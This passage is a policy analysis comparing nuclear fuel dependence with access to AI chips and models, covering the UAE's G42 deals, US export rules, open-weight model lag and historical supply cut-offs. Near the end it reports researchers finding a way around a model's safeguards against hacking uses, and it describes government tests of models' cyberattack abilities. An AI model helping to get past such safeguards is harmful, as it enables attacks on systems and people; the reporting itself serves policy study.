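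Joint ownership did not keep the technology secret. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor, copied centrifuge designs and took them home. Pakistan used them for its bomb program, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Sealed, or "black box", centrifuges are meant to prevent this kind of copying. The supplier builds them, installs them and replaces those that fail. The host feeds in uranium and collects the product but never sees inside a centrifuge or learns to make one. Urenco's plant in New Mexico and the French company Orano's plant at Tricastin both work this way. The Tricastin centrifuges come from a manufacturer that Urenco and Orano own together.

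These precedents are weaker than they look because the United States and France already had nuclear weapons and Urenco was mainly protecting trade secrets. In a country without nuclear weapons, sealing the machines would make it harder to build a second, hidden plant. It would not stop a government from expelling the supplier's staff and reconnecting the machines to make weapon-grade uranium, though broken machines would then be hard to replace.

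Advanced AI chips are much like sealed centrifuges. A state that owns 100,000 of them learns almost nothing about how to manufacture one, but it can use them to train any model it likes. The UAE's AI deals therefore let it acquire the most sensitive AI equipment under supervision, whereas its 2009 nuclear agreement required it to give up the nuclear equivalent.

### How G42 got its chips

The main Emirati party to the AI deals is G42, an Abu Dhabi company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 had bought servers from Huawei, a Chinese company under American sanctions. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in December 2023 that the company would phase out Huawei hardware (Fortune, 2023).

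Four months later, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, according to Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which despite its name is a contract between companies. Microsoft (2024) says they developed it in close consultation with both governments. It covers cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* adds that Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology. G42 also agreed to move its data platform to Microsoft's cloud, replacing a Chinese supplier with an American one.

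A much larger deal followed in May 2025, when President Donald Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The two governments announced a campus of data centers that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power, with G42 leading the consortium to build it (U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025)). G42 is building the first gigawatt, a $30 billion project called Stargate UAE, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate it.

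While the terms were still under negotiation, Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025) reported in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* that the UAE would be able to import 500,000 advanced chips a year until 2027. One-fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers in the country. Over the life of the deal, G42 could buy about four times as much computing power as it could have under the Biden administration's diffusion rule, which Washington never enforced. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centers.

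The chips arrived slowly. In September 2025 Washington licensed Microsoft to ship chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s. Smith said these would go into Microsoft's own data centers in the UAE, according to Middle East Online's *Microsoft announces $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE*. G42 had to wait until November for approval to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as did Humain, a Saudi company (Pietsch (2025), *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The first chips under the 2025 deal reached the UAE in May 2026, a year after the deal was announced.

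### What Washington can see

The November approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Commerce Department said it would monitor. The department did not publish the requirements. In a memo, the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank that favors the deals, urged the department to publish them because other countries could not follow rules they had not seen.

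G42 calls its compliance system the Regulated Technology Environment. In its press release, carried in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, the company says it pioneered the framework and that the framework is approved under Commerce Department guidelines. The State Department called the system "already operational" after U.S. and UAE officials met in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

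G42 has also offered a monitoring system called the Common Operating Picture. According to Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*, it would continuously verify where the American chips are, who physically controls them and whether their users are authorized. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says it will use cryptography to track every workload. But the embassy describes the system as a pilot, and in March the State Department said only that G42 and its American partners were exploring it.

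If the monitoring works, American officials would know far more about these chips than the IAEA learns about a reactor from periodic inspections. But the IAEA answers to many governments and sells nothing, while the United States is both inspector and supplier, and its companies compete with G42 for customers. American officials could also infer something about what Emirati ministries are doing with the chips from a log of who uses them and when.

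### The July 2026 rule

In July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into a more favorable export-control group, alongside India, South Korea and many European states. It did not free chip exports to the whole country. A shipment needs no license only if the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list, which Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out:

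- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, with no expiry date. State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify.
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries, also with no expiry date.

Any other company can apply to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The rule also includes a promise to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm.

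To keep their status without applying again, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline. Morgan Lewis's *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule never defines this phrase. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 declined to comment. Such a sale would secure chips for the UAE's national champion by giving up the country's control of it.

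The expiry date matters less to the government, which can keep receiving chips in its own name. But it would need its own staff and facilities to use this right fully, since its contractors are not on the list. It also has no guarantee against a change in US policy. The nuclear agreement binds both governments for 30 years, whereas Washington wrote the chip rule alone. The Commerce Department put the rule into effect without advance notice or public comment, and could presumably withdraw it the same way.

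### Who controls what, and how much is running

| Part | Who owns it | Who operates it | Who inspects it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barakah reactors | Abu Dhabi's state nuclear company and KEPCO | A joint venture of the two | IAEA and the Emirati regulator | The UAE; fuel suppliers, slowly, if all refused |
| Stargate UAE | G42's subsidiary Khazna, for the buildings | OpenAI and Oracle | US Commerce Department, through conditions on the chips | The operators; the UAE; Washington, through orders to the operators |
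| G42's own chips | G42 | G42 | US Commerce Department, through G42's reports | The UAE; Washington, for new chips and spare parts |
| Microsoft's data centers | Microsoft | Microsoft | US Commerce Department, through license conditions | Microsoft; the UAE; Washington |
| American AI models | Their developers | The developers or their cloud partners | The developers | The developers or Washington, at once |

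The UAE is strongest in land, electricity and buildings, and G42 also has chips of its own. But a foreign party could cut off the most advanced models, and much of the hardware they run on, without the UAE's agreement.

No part of the campus was in service by early December 2026. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was beginning to test the facility before use. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna was also about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt data center in Ajman. Earlier official estimates for the first stage of the campus had run as high as 500 megawatts. Microsoft's computing arrived sooner. Microsoft (2025) said that it had already accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the country and could now add the equivalent of 60,400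 more.

The campus's progress toward its planned size can be estimated from the power its chips need. An advanced chip needs about 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling, so 100,000 chips need about 130 to 180 megawatts.

| | Chips | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| G42's November 2025 approval | 35,000 | 46–63 megawatts |
| G42's reported share for one year (20% of 500,000) | 100,000 | 130–180 megawatts |
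| The UAE's whole quota for one year | 500,000 | 650–900 megawatts |
| The whole quota for three years | 1.5 million | 1,950–2,700 megawatts |
| A full campus | 2.8–3.8 million | 5,000 megawatts |

The Middle East Institute uses a higher figure for power, 200 megawatts per 100,000 chips (500,000 chips per gigawatt). A year of G42's share would exactly fill the two finished buildings at that figure, and nearly fill them at the lower ones. The chips in G42's first approval would fill only a quarter to a third of those buildings. Even three years of the whole national quota would fill only about half the campus.

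Power is also a constraint. Zanon (2026) estimates in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. That is roughly what all four reactors at Barakah supply.

A hundred thousand chips a year is still a lot for one company, and within the range used to train leading models. But G42 may not keep them for Emirati models. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* predicted that American customers would use and resell the computing power from its facility. In that case, the UAE would earn rent from the chips and gain experience running data centers, but less experience making AI.

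### A model, a new dependence or a leak

The embassy calls the partnership a "gold standard", the phrase American officials used for the 2009 nuclear agreement. The Middle East Institute's memo describes the chip approvals as a "plug-and-play" framework that the other Gulf states, East Africa and South Asia could copy. Morgan Lewis also expects the July rule to be the template if Washington offers other partners similar treatment.

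Few countries could copy the UAE's approach. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and it has plentiful energy and close military ties with Washington. Countries with less to offer have fared worse. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a high risk that the chips would end up elsewhere (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026)). The rule exempts American companies in those countries, so ownership matters there as well.

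TNW describes the UAE's position as a new form of dependence, in which G42 gave up its Chinese equipment, then let Washington monitor its data centers, and received only a permission that expires. This criticism is largely right about G42, but it understates what the UAE has gained. Washington can't recall installed chips as easily as it can order a developer to switch off a model. The UAE also has some leverage over the United States, which wants its money, its military cooperation and its energy for American AI companies. Still, the UAE has given up the protection of a second supplier. "We are not hedging," its ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, has said of its commitment to American technology. Applying Pettit's straight-talk test to that statement would mean establishing whether he could safely have said anything else.

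American critics worry more about leaks to China. Hawkins and colleagues reported that some Pentagon officials doubted G42 would break completely with Chinese companies, and that others in Washington feared China might obtain chips from the UAE or use them remotely. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut those ties.

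Smuggling seems a smaller danger than remote use at a large, monitored campus, because a rack of the newest chips weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling. Remote use is harder to detect, since a customer whose paperwork is in order may be acting for someone else. The November 2026 rule therefore requires a license for any data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in a technical unit, equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips counted across linked sites. The rule also covers chips that change use after delivery, so American law still applies to them when an Emirati company owns them. To make the rule enforceable, G42's monitoring would have to establish who the customers really are.

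A later US administration could reverse the arrangement if it saw it as a favor from the Trump administration. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July rule's favorable treatment of MGX. MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the Trump family. Democrats in Congress have also questioned the purchase of 49 percent of World Liberty Financial by a firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoun. Helberg rejected the suggestion that this had bought the UAE its chips, and TNW notes that there has been no finding of improper conduct.

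### The strikes of March 2026

Ownership and good relations with a supplier do not protect a data center from attack by a third country. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Its attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In April the Iranian armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map of its location near an air base that hosts American troops.

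In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) argues that the Gulf's cheap energy, patient capital and nearness to users in Asia and Africa will outlast the war. He counts 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones launched by 6 May, of which 150 missiles and 253 drones hit something, and concludes that defending data centers is feasible. The defenses' failure rate of about 5 percent is low, but it still meant 403 impacts, and a few could disable a campus with billions of dollars of equipment.

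Emirati officials seem to have drawn that lesson. Reuters' sources said the first phase would continue with added protection, while the rest of the campus would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering air defenses, underground halls and, for the military's most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

Hosting the hardware at home made the UAE less vulnerable to an order from Washington but left it more exposed to Iranian missiles. A country that rents AI from data centers on several continents would be less exposed to an attack on any one of them. American partners made the UAE project possible, but their involvement also helped make it a target.

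## The case for many suppliers instead of self-sufficiency

The UAE won access to American chips partly by giving up its Chinese suppliers. A state can instead keep several suppliers competing for its business. Supporters of this strategy argue that a state only needs to make sure no single supplier can coerce it, and that this costs far less than building a national enrichment plant or AI model.

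Buying from many suppliers addresses the concern that dependence gives suppliers power, as well as the risk of a shortage. Even a hostile supplier has little leverage over a customer who can buy the same thing elsewhere at about the same price. The strategy does not address the complaint that profits and skilled jobs go abroad.

Buying from many suppliers is also cheaper than self-sufficiency for a country with few reactors. Power Magazine reports that Urenco has invested about $5 billion in its New Mexico plant since 2012, and that the plant produces about 4.3 million SWU a year. At the same cost per SWU of capacity, enough for one large reactor would cost about $170 million, and a plant that small would lose the economies of scale.

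A country with several suppliers still needs a stockpile to draw on while it replaces one of them. If a supplier provides a share s of what the country uses, and replacing it takes T years, the stockpile must cover s × T years of consumption. A country that buys a third of its fuel from each of three suppliers, and needs eighteen months to replace one, should hold six months' supply. With a single supplier, it would need eighteen months' supply.

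### Four sellers of enrichment

Russia's Rosatom has more than 27 million SWU of annual enrichment capacity, about 44 percent of the world total. Urenco has a little under a third, and China's CNNC and France's Orano each have roughly 12 to 14 percent. A buyer that rules out Russia and hesitates to depend on China is left with two European companies, Urenco and Orano, which share a centrifuge manufacturer.

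Buyers have also lost some bargaining power. Competition protects a customer only if other sellers have supply available, and the Al Habtoor Research Centre describes a shift since 2023 from three decades of oversupply to a market in which enrichment is a bottleneck. According to World Nuclear News' *Urenco reports order book at record levels*, spot prices are still rising.

### Replacing Russian fuel

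The best test of the strategy is the effort to replace Russian fuel in Soviet-designed VVER reactors. These reactors use hexagonal fuel assemblies that for decades came almost entirely from Russia. A new supplier has to design an assembly that fits among the old ones. The operator then runs a few for several years and inspects them, and the national regulator decides whether to license larger batches.

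Ukraine began working with the American company Westinghouse on an alternative to Russian reactor fuel in 2000 and loaded the first six test assemblies in 2005. In 2012, workers found damage to some of the Westinghouse assemblies loaded since 2005, and the regulator stopped further loading. A redesigned version went into a reactor in 2015, fifteen years after the project began. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine already had a working alternative for its larger reactors and could stop buying Russian fuel. Its two smaller reactors use a different assembly, and the first of them received Westinghouse fuel in September 2023.

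The strategy worked only because Ukraine started two decades before it needed the result. No affordable stock of fuel would have lasted through a fifteen-year search for a new supplier. Ukraine also had to tolerate damaged fuel, which a government under no threat might not have done. The Czech power station at Temelín, for example, started up with Westinghouse fuel but changed to Russian fuel in 2010 after trouble with bent assemblies. Among EU countries with VVERs, Bulgaria and Finland loaded Westinghouse fuel in 2024.

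A fuel assembly made in the West can still contain uranium enriched in Russia. According to S&P Global's *EU enriched uranium imports from Russia rise* (2026), Russia's share of enrichment deliveries to EU power companies fell only from 23.6 percent in 2024 to 22.6 percent in 2025, while the quantity rose from 2.45 to 2.74 million SWU. The share from EU plants grew from 64 to 73 percent. The EU has not banned Russian enriched uranium. The companies have bought more nuclear material than they load into reactors, so some of the Russian deliveries may be going into stocks they would need if supplies were cut off.

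### The American effort

The last waivers from the American ban on Russian enriched uranium expire at the end of 2027. Sobalvarro (2025) estimates that losing Russian supply will leave a gap of about 25 percent (Russia's share in 2024 was about 20 percent). Sobalvarro also estimates that five other facilities the government selected as possible suppliers will probably not be running by 2028.

Urenco plans a second American plant with a capacity of 2.1 million SWU, about a sixth of US demand. It expects to start production in 2032 and reach full capacity by 2036. If nothing else filled the gap between 2028 and 2032, an annual shortfall of 20 to 25 percent would add up to 80 to 100 percent of one year's national consumption.

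Sobalvarro expects imports from allies to fill much of the gap. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026) reports that Urenco is adding 1.5 million SWU a year of capacity in the Netherlands by 2030 and 0.3 million in Germany. But Russia delivers roughly 5 to 6 million SWU a year to the EU and the United States combined, so Europeans and Americans who want to replace those deliveries will compete for the same new capacity. Orano is also expanding, which will help.

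The American company Centrus plans to install 120 centrifuges to make fuel that is more highly enriched than ordinary reactor fuel. Several new reactor designs need this fuel, and Russia has dominated its supply. Another company, BWXT, has a contract to establish a supply of "unobligated" uranium, which is free of the peaceful-use conditions that foreign suppliers attach. The United States needs such uranium for military purposes, and adding foreign suppliers cannot meet that need if they all impose the same condition.

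### What a second AI supplier requires

Changing AI suppliers is much faster than changing reactor fuel, because most developers sell access through similar interfaces. But two models rarely respond identically to the same instructions, so an agency that switches has to retest whatever it built on the first one. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) advises organizations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve and practice switching to it. A White House memorandum of June 2026 likewise directs American national-security agencies to use diverse suppliers.

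Each precaution covers a different kind of failure.

| Precaution | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A second cloud company | An outage or a dispute with the first | The developer withdraws the model from both |
| A second developer in the same country | One company's failure or a price rise | Their government restricts both |
| A developer in another country | An order from one government | Both governments refuse |
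| Stored open weights on rented chips | Withdrawal of the model | The owner of the chips ends the lease |
| Stored open weights on the state's own chips | Any sudden cut-off | The model and the chips become outdated |

Adding a second cloud provider offers the least independence. When the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, customers who used them through other companies' clouds also lost access, because the order applied to the developer.

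A large open model is easy to store but harder to run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. To run the model, however, chips need to hold the weights in their own fast memory. An Nvidia H100 chip usually has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 35 of them, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion, which implies about $2–3 million for 64.

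A whole government would need many such installations. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that enough capacity for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, plus a few million for each model adapted to a national language. On current trends, a single training run for a leading model will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and a state that wanted to keep up would have to spend more on each new model.

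Some countries would struggle to run a large model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a count in which only 30 countries had public cloud centers with AI chips. Smaller models partly address this problem. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of leading systems within a year.

### How far open models trail

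If the reserve model is much worse than the one it replaces, a government could still be coerced by the threat of losing the better one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models trail closed ones by finding the first date on which a publicly available closed model had reached each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

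Other measurements give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own general index in the first part of 2026. Epoch's Barry tested GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on cybersecurity in October 2026 for *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a longer lag on those with secret questions.

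| Measurement | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|
| General index, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| General index, average for early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Nine public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Eight private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

The difference between public and private test scores suggests that some open models do better on familiar tests than on new work. A government choosing a reserve model should therefore try the candidates on its own tasks.

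British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. In one test, described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they gave models 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code and asked for working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for the previous best open model. But it never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

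The testers also built a simulated company network, with no active defenders, that an attacker could take over in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times. The comparison somewhat exaggerates what Kimi's users were missing, because the testers had switched off safeguards that restrict the public versions of the American models.

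The lag matters much less for routine work. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many everyday tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Mozilla promotes open software, but Woodward and Rogoyski, who want governments to keep access to the best closed models, agree that much defensive security work doesn't need them. A tax office could probably manage with a stored model, though a security agency would lose more by relying on one.

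### How long a stored model stays useful

A stored model cannot be recalled, but it falls further behind the closed models every day, as Raschka's own figures show. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. A state that received the model on its release day, and nothing newer for a year, would end up about 14 months behind.

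Relying on an older reserve model wouldn't matter much for translating forms, but it would for defending networks. Woodward and Rogoyski cite British government tests in which the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as its counterpart from eighteen months earlier. A state therefore has to keep replacing its reserve model, whereas the uranium in a fuel bank is as useful after ten years as when it was new.

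The replacements would probably come from China. Judging by Raschka's figures, if Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing weights, other countries would at first lose about three months of progress, the difference between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo. The loss would grow if American companies then had less reason to publish their own models. Woodward and Rogoyski think Beijing might stop publication if, for example, somebody used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests.

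In August 2026 Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said it was the first time to their knowledge that a Chinese lab had publicly given this reason (ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). The lab later published the model, but the episode shows that a company's safety policy, like a government order, can interrupt supply.

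Washington could also restrict Chinese open models, at least for American companies and the clouds they run. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others publicly defended open weights in July 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says Washington considered a ban and decided against it. Under a ban, a foreign government that had already stored the weights on its own machines would have kept them, but one that used the models through an American cloud might have lost access.

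### Suppliers that fail together

A state that can buy from five American AI developers is less secure than it may appear, because one government can restrict all five. Woodward and Rogoyski report that other leading developers have already accepted a government right to approve who may use their most advanced systems.

Suppose, for illustration, that each company has a 5 percent chance of failing a customer in a given year for its own reasons, and each government has a 2 percent chance of cutting that customer off. With two suppliers in one country, the chance of losing both is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05², or about 2.2 percent. A third supplier in that country lowers the chance of losing them all only to about 2.0 percent, because the government can still cut off all three at once. With two suppliers under governments that act independently, each fails with a probability of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or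 6.9 percent, and the chance of losing both is about 0.5 percent. Adding one supplier in a second country therefore reduces the risk more than adding any number in the first.

Supplier governments do not always act independently of one another. Western suppliers of enrichment would probably refuse a state under investigation for a weapons program, and Russia and China also belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. AI companies also share a financial risk. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the leading American developers depend on continued investor confidence, so a market crash could weaken several at once.

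Diversifying suppliers is hardest for chips. Nvidia, Google and others design rival AI chips, but one company, TSMC, makes most of them in Taiwan, so switching between designers gives a buyer little protection against an accident or a war there. TSMC in turn relies on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuits. Compute is also concentrated in the United States, so buyers have few places to rent chips elsewhere. Chips that a state already owns would keep working if supplies stopped, so buying some in advance is the closest equivalent to a fuel stock, although chips become outdated.

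### When diversity does the work of sovereignty

A state can rely on several suppliers instead of producing for itself if it could lose every supplier under any one government and still have enough to last until it replaced them. A European power company with two licensed fuel designs, enrichment contracts outside Russia and a year or two of stocks meets that standard. So does a ministry that can move its routine work from an American model to one stored on its own computers. A ministry with accounts at three American developers does not, because all three are under the same government.

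The state must also prepare before a dispute begins. Ukraine took fifteen years to get a reliable second source of fuel, and Temelín's operator went back to its first supplier when the second one's fuel disappointed. Testing an alternative AI model takes far less time, but a government that has never moved a working service to its reserve model can't be sure the move will succeed.

Buying from many suppliers does not help a state that wants something all of them oppose, such as material for a weapon. It also does little for a state that needs the best AI for its defense, because few developers make it and most of them are American. States with these aims have stronger reasons to want their own capability.

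Finally, somebody has to pay for the second supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski cite satellite navigation, where Europe, Russia and China spent a combined tens of billions of dollars on their own systems because the United States might deny them GPS. Most phones can now use several of these systems, so countries that have never launched a satellite no longer depend on one government for navigation, but only because larger powers refused to rely on the United States. AI importers are in a similar position with Chinese open models, except that the Chinese companies can stop releasing new ones at any time.

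## Whether suppliers keep their promises: cut-offs from 1974 to 2026

Access can replace national capability only if the access lasts. Importers who doubt it will last tend to cite the same four cases. Three concern nuclear fuel, and the fourth is the US order of June 2026 that shut off two of Anthropic's AI models.

| | US enrichment orders | Tarapur reactors, India | Eurodif plant, Iran's share | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
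|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Long-term contracts for friendly countries | Fuel for 30 years from 1963 | A tenth of the output | Commercial service, and a US policy of supplying allies |
| Trigger | Full order books in 1974 | India's 1974 nuclear test, then a 1978 US law | Revolution and unpaid bills in 1979 | A way around Fable's safeguards |
| Notice | None for new customers | Two years | None | None |
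| Who lost supply | Countries without firm contracts | One power station | Iran | Every user, American or foreign |
| How it ended | Orders reopened about five years later | France took over the supply | Cash settlement in 1991 | Withdrawal of the order after 18 days |
| What recipients did next | Europeans bought from their own plants | India found other suppliers | Iran began secret work on centrifuges | France promised more money for its own AI |

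### The American order books close

Until the 1970s the United States was the only country selling uranium enrichment outside the communist world, and it seemed ready to sell much more. In 1973–74 a congressional subcommittee considered allowing the European Community enough enriched uranium to fuel 35,000 megawatts of reactors.

Demand then exceeded what the enrichment plants could supply. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran them, calculated that it could serve about 290,000 megawatts of reactors worldwide. By July 1973 it had signed contracts for 107,000 megawatts, including 26,000 for foreign customers. Its new contracts required customers to commit years ahead, and the oil crisis that autumn made nuclear power more attractive. Orders used up the remaining capacity within about a year, and in the summer of 1974 the AEC stopped signing. Some late applicants got only conditional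 contracts, which depended on regulators letting power stations reuse plutonium and so buy less enriched uranium.

Customers with firm contracts kept their fuel, so the United States broke no signed promise. But other governments had assumed that the United States would always sell to a friendly country, and they could see that politics affected the allocation. Weeks before the closure, President Nixon had promised nuclear fuel to Egypt and Israel. GAO's review of the allocation for Congress listed "maintenance of leverage" in the international nuclear field among the policy issues.

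The US government hoped that private industry would build the next enrichment plant. The State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group* describes a plan led by the engineering company Bechtel for a plant producing 9 million separative work units (SWU) a year, at a cost of nearly $3 billion, but nobody built it. The United States accepted no new enrichment orders for about five years, according to a memo at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. In 1978 the government began offering easier terms. An official told NRC commissioners that the earlier ten-year contracts had put the burden on power companies, while the new ones shared the risk.

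By then customers were leaving. NRC staff learned in April 1979 that Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organization, had ended American contracts for three German reactors. Germany and Spain gave up four more contracts, but these were for projects they had cancelled or delayed.

The closure gave customers to Europe's enrichment companies, Urenco and Eurodif, which both already existed by 1973. It also helped push Brazil toward West Germany. The shortage the commission feared never arrived, because power companies around the world cancelled many of the reactors for which they had reserved fuel.

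### A signed agreement and a later law

The United States went back on a signed agreement to supply fuel for two reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai. The American company General Electric built the reactors, which started up in 1969. The 1963 agreement committed the United States to supply their enriched uranium for 30 years and India to use no other fuel in them.

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor, separate from Tarapur, that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The act barred reactor fuel exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state that did not accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, and gave existing customers two years to comply. India allowed inspectors into Tarapur but not into all its other nuclear plants.

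In 1980 the NRC refused to license two more shipments of fuel to India. President Carter overruled it, and the Senate let the exports go ahead by 48 votes to 46. These were the last US shipments, and two years later the United States and India agreed that France would supply the fuel. When the 30-year agreement expired in 1993, France also insisted on safeguards on all of India's nuclear facilities, and India turned to China and then Russia.

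Each side accused the other of breaking its word first. American officials said that India had abused peaceful assistance, and Indian officials replied that nobody had used Tarapur's fuel for a bomb. Both points are true. Other importers worried more that Congress had added a condition to an agreement halfway through its term. But India had two years' warning and a replacement supplier, and the Tarapur reactors kept running.

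### A share in someone else's plant

Iran tried to secure its nuclear fuel supply by investing in the Eurodif enrichment plant. In the mid-1970s the Shah's government lent France $1 billion to help build the plant and acquired an indirect 10 percent share, with a right to a tenth of the output.

After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled most of the Shah's nuclear program and stopped paying Eurodif. Iran later asked for its money back and for enriched uranium, but France refused to deliver the uranium. The dispute lasted until 1991, when a final settlement brought France's repayments to about $1.6 billion. Iran kept its share in the plant but received no fuel from it.

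Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that Iran cannot rely on foreign partners, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest. Iran stopped paying first, and it had no working power reactor that could use the fuel until 2011. It started secret work on centrifuges in the mid-1980s, during its war with Iraq, so concern about reactor fuel may not have been its main reason. Still, Eurodif shows how little control a minority shareholder has over a plant in another country.

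### Eighteen days in June 2026

The promise behind American AI was mostly political. In its July 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration spoke of getting allies to build on American technology. In early June 2026, after weeks of negotiations, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos, but the EU lost it within days (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

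Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, with safeguards to keep users from its strongest hacking abilities. According to GMF's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around them, and Amazon's chief executive alerted senior officials.

The two sides disagreed about how serious this was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the method could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular program and repair its flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, known weaknesses that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find.

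The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June required a license before any foreign person, even an Anthropic employee in the United States, could use either model. Americans lost access too because the company could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged on, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company's less powerful models kept working.

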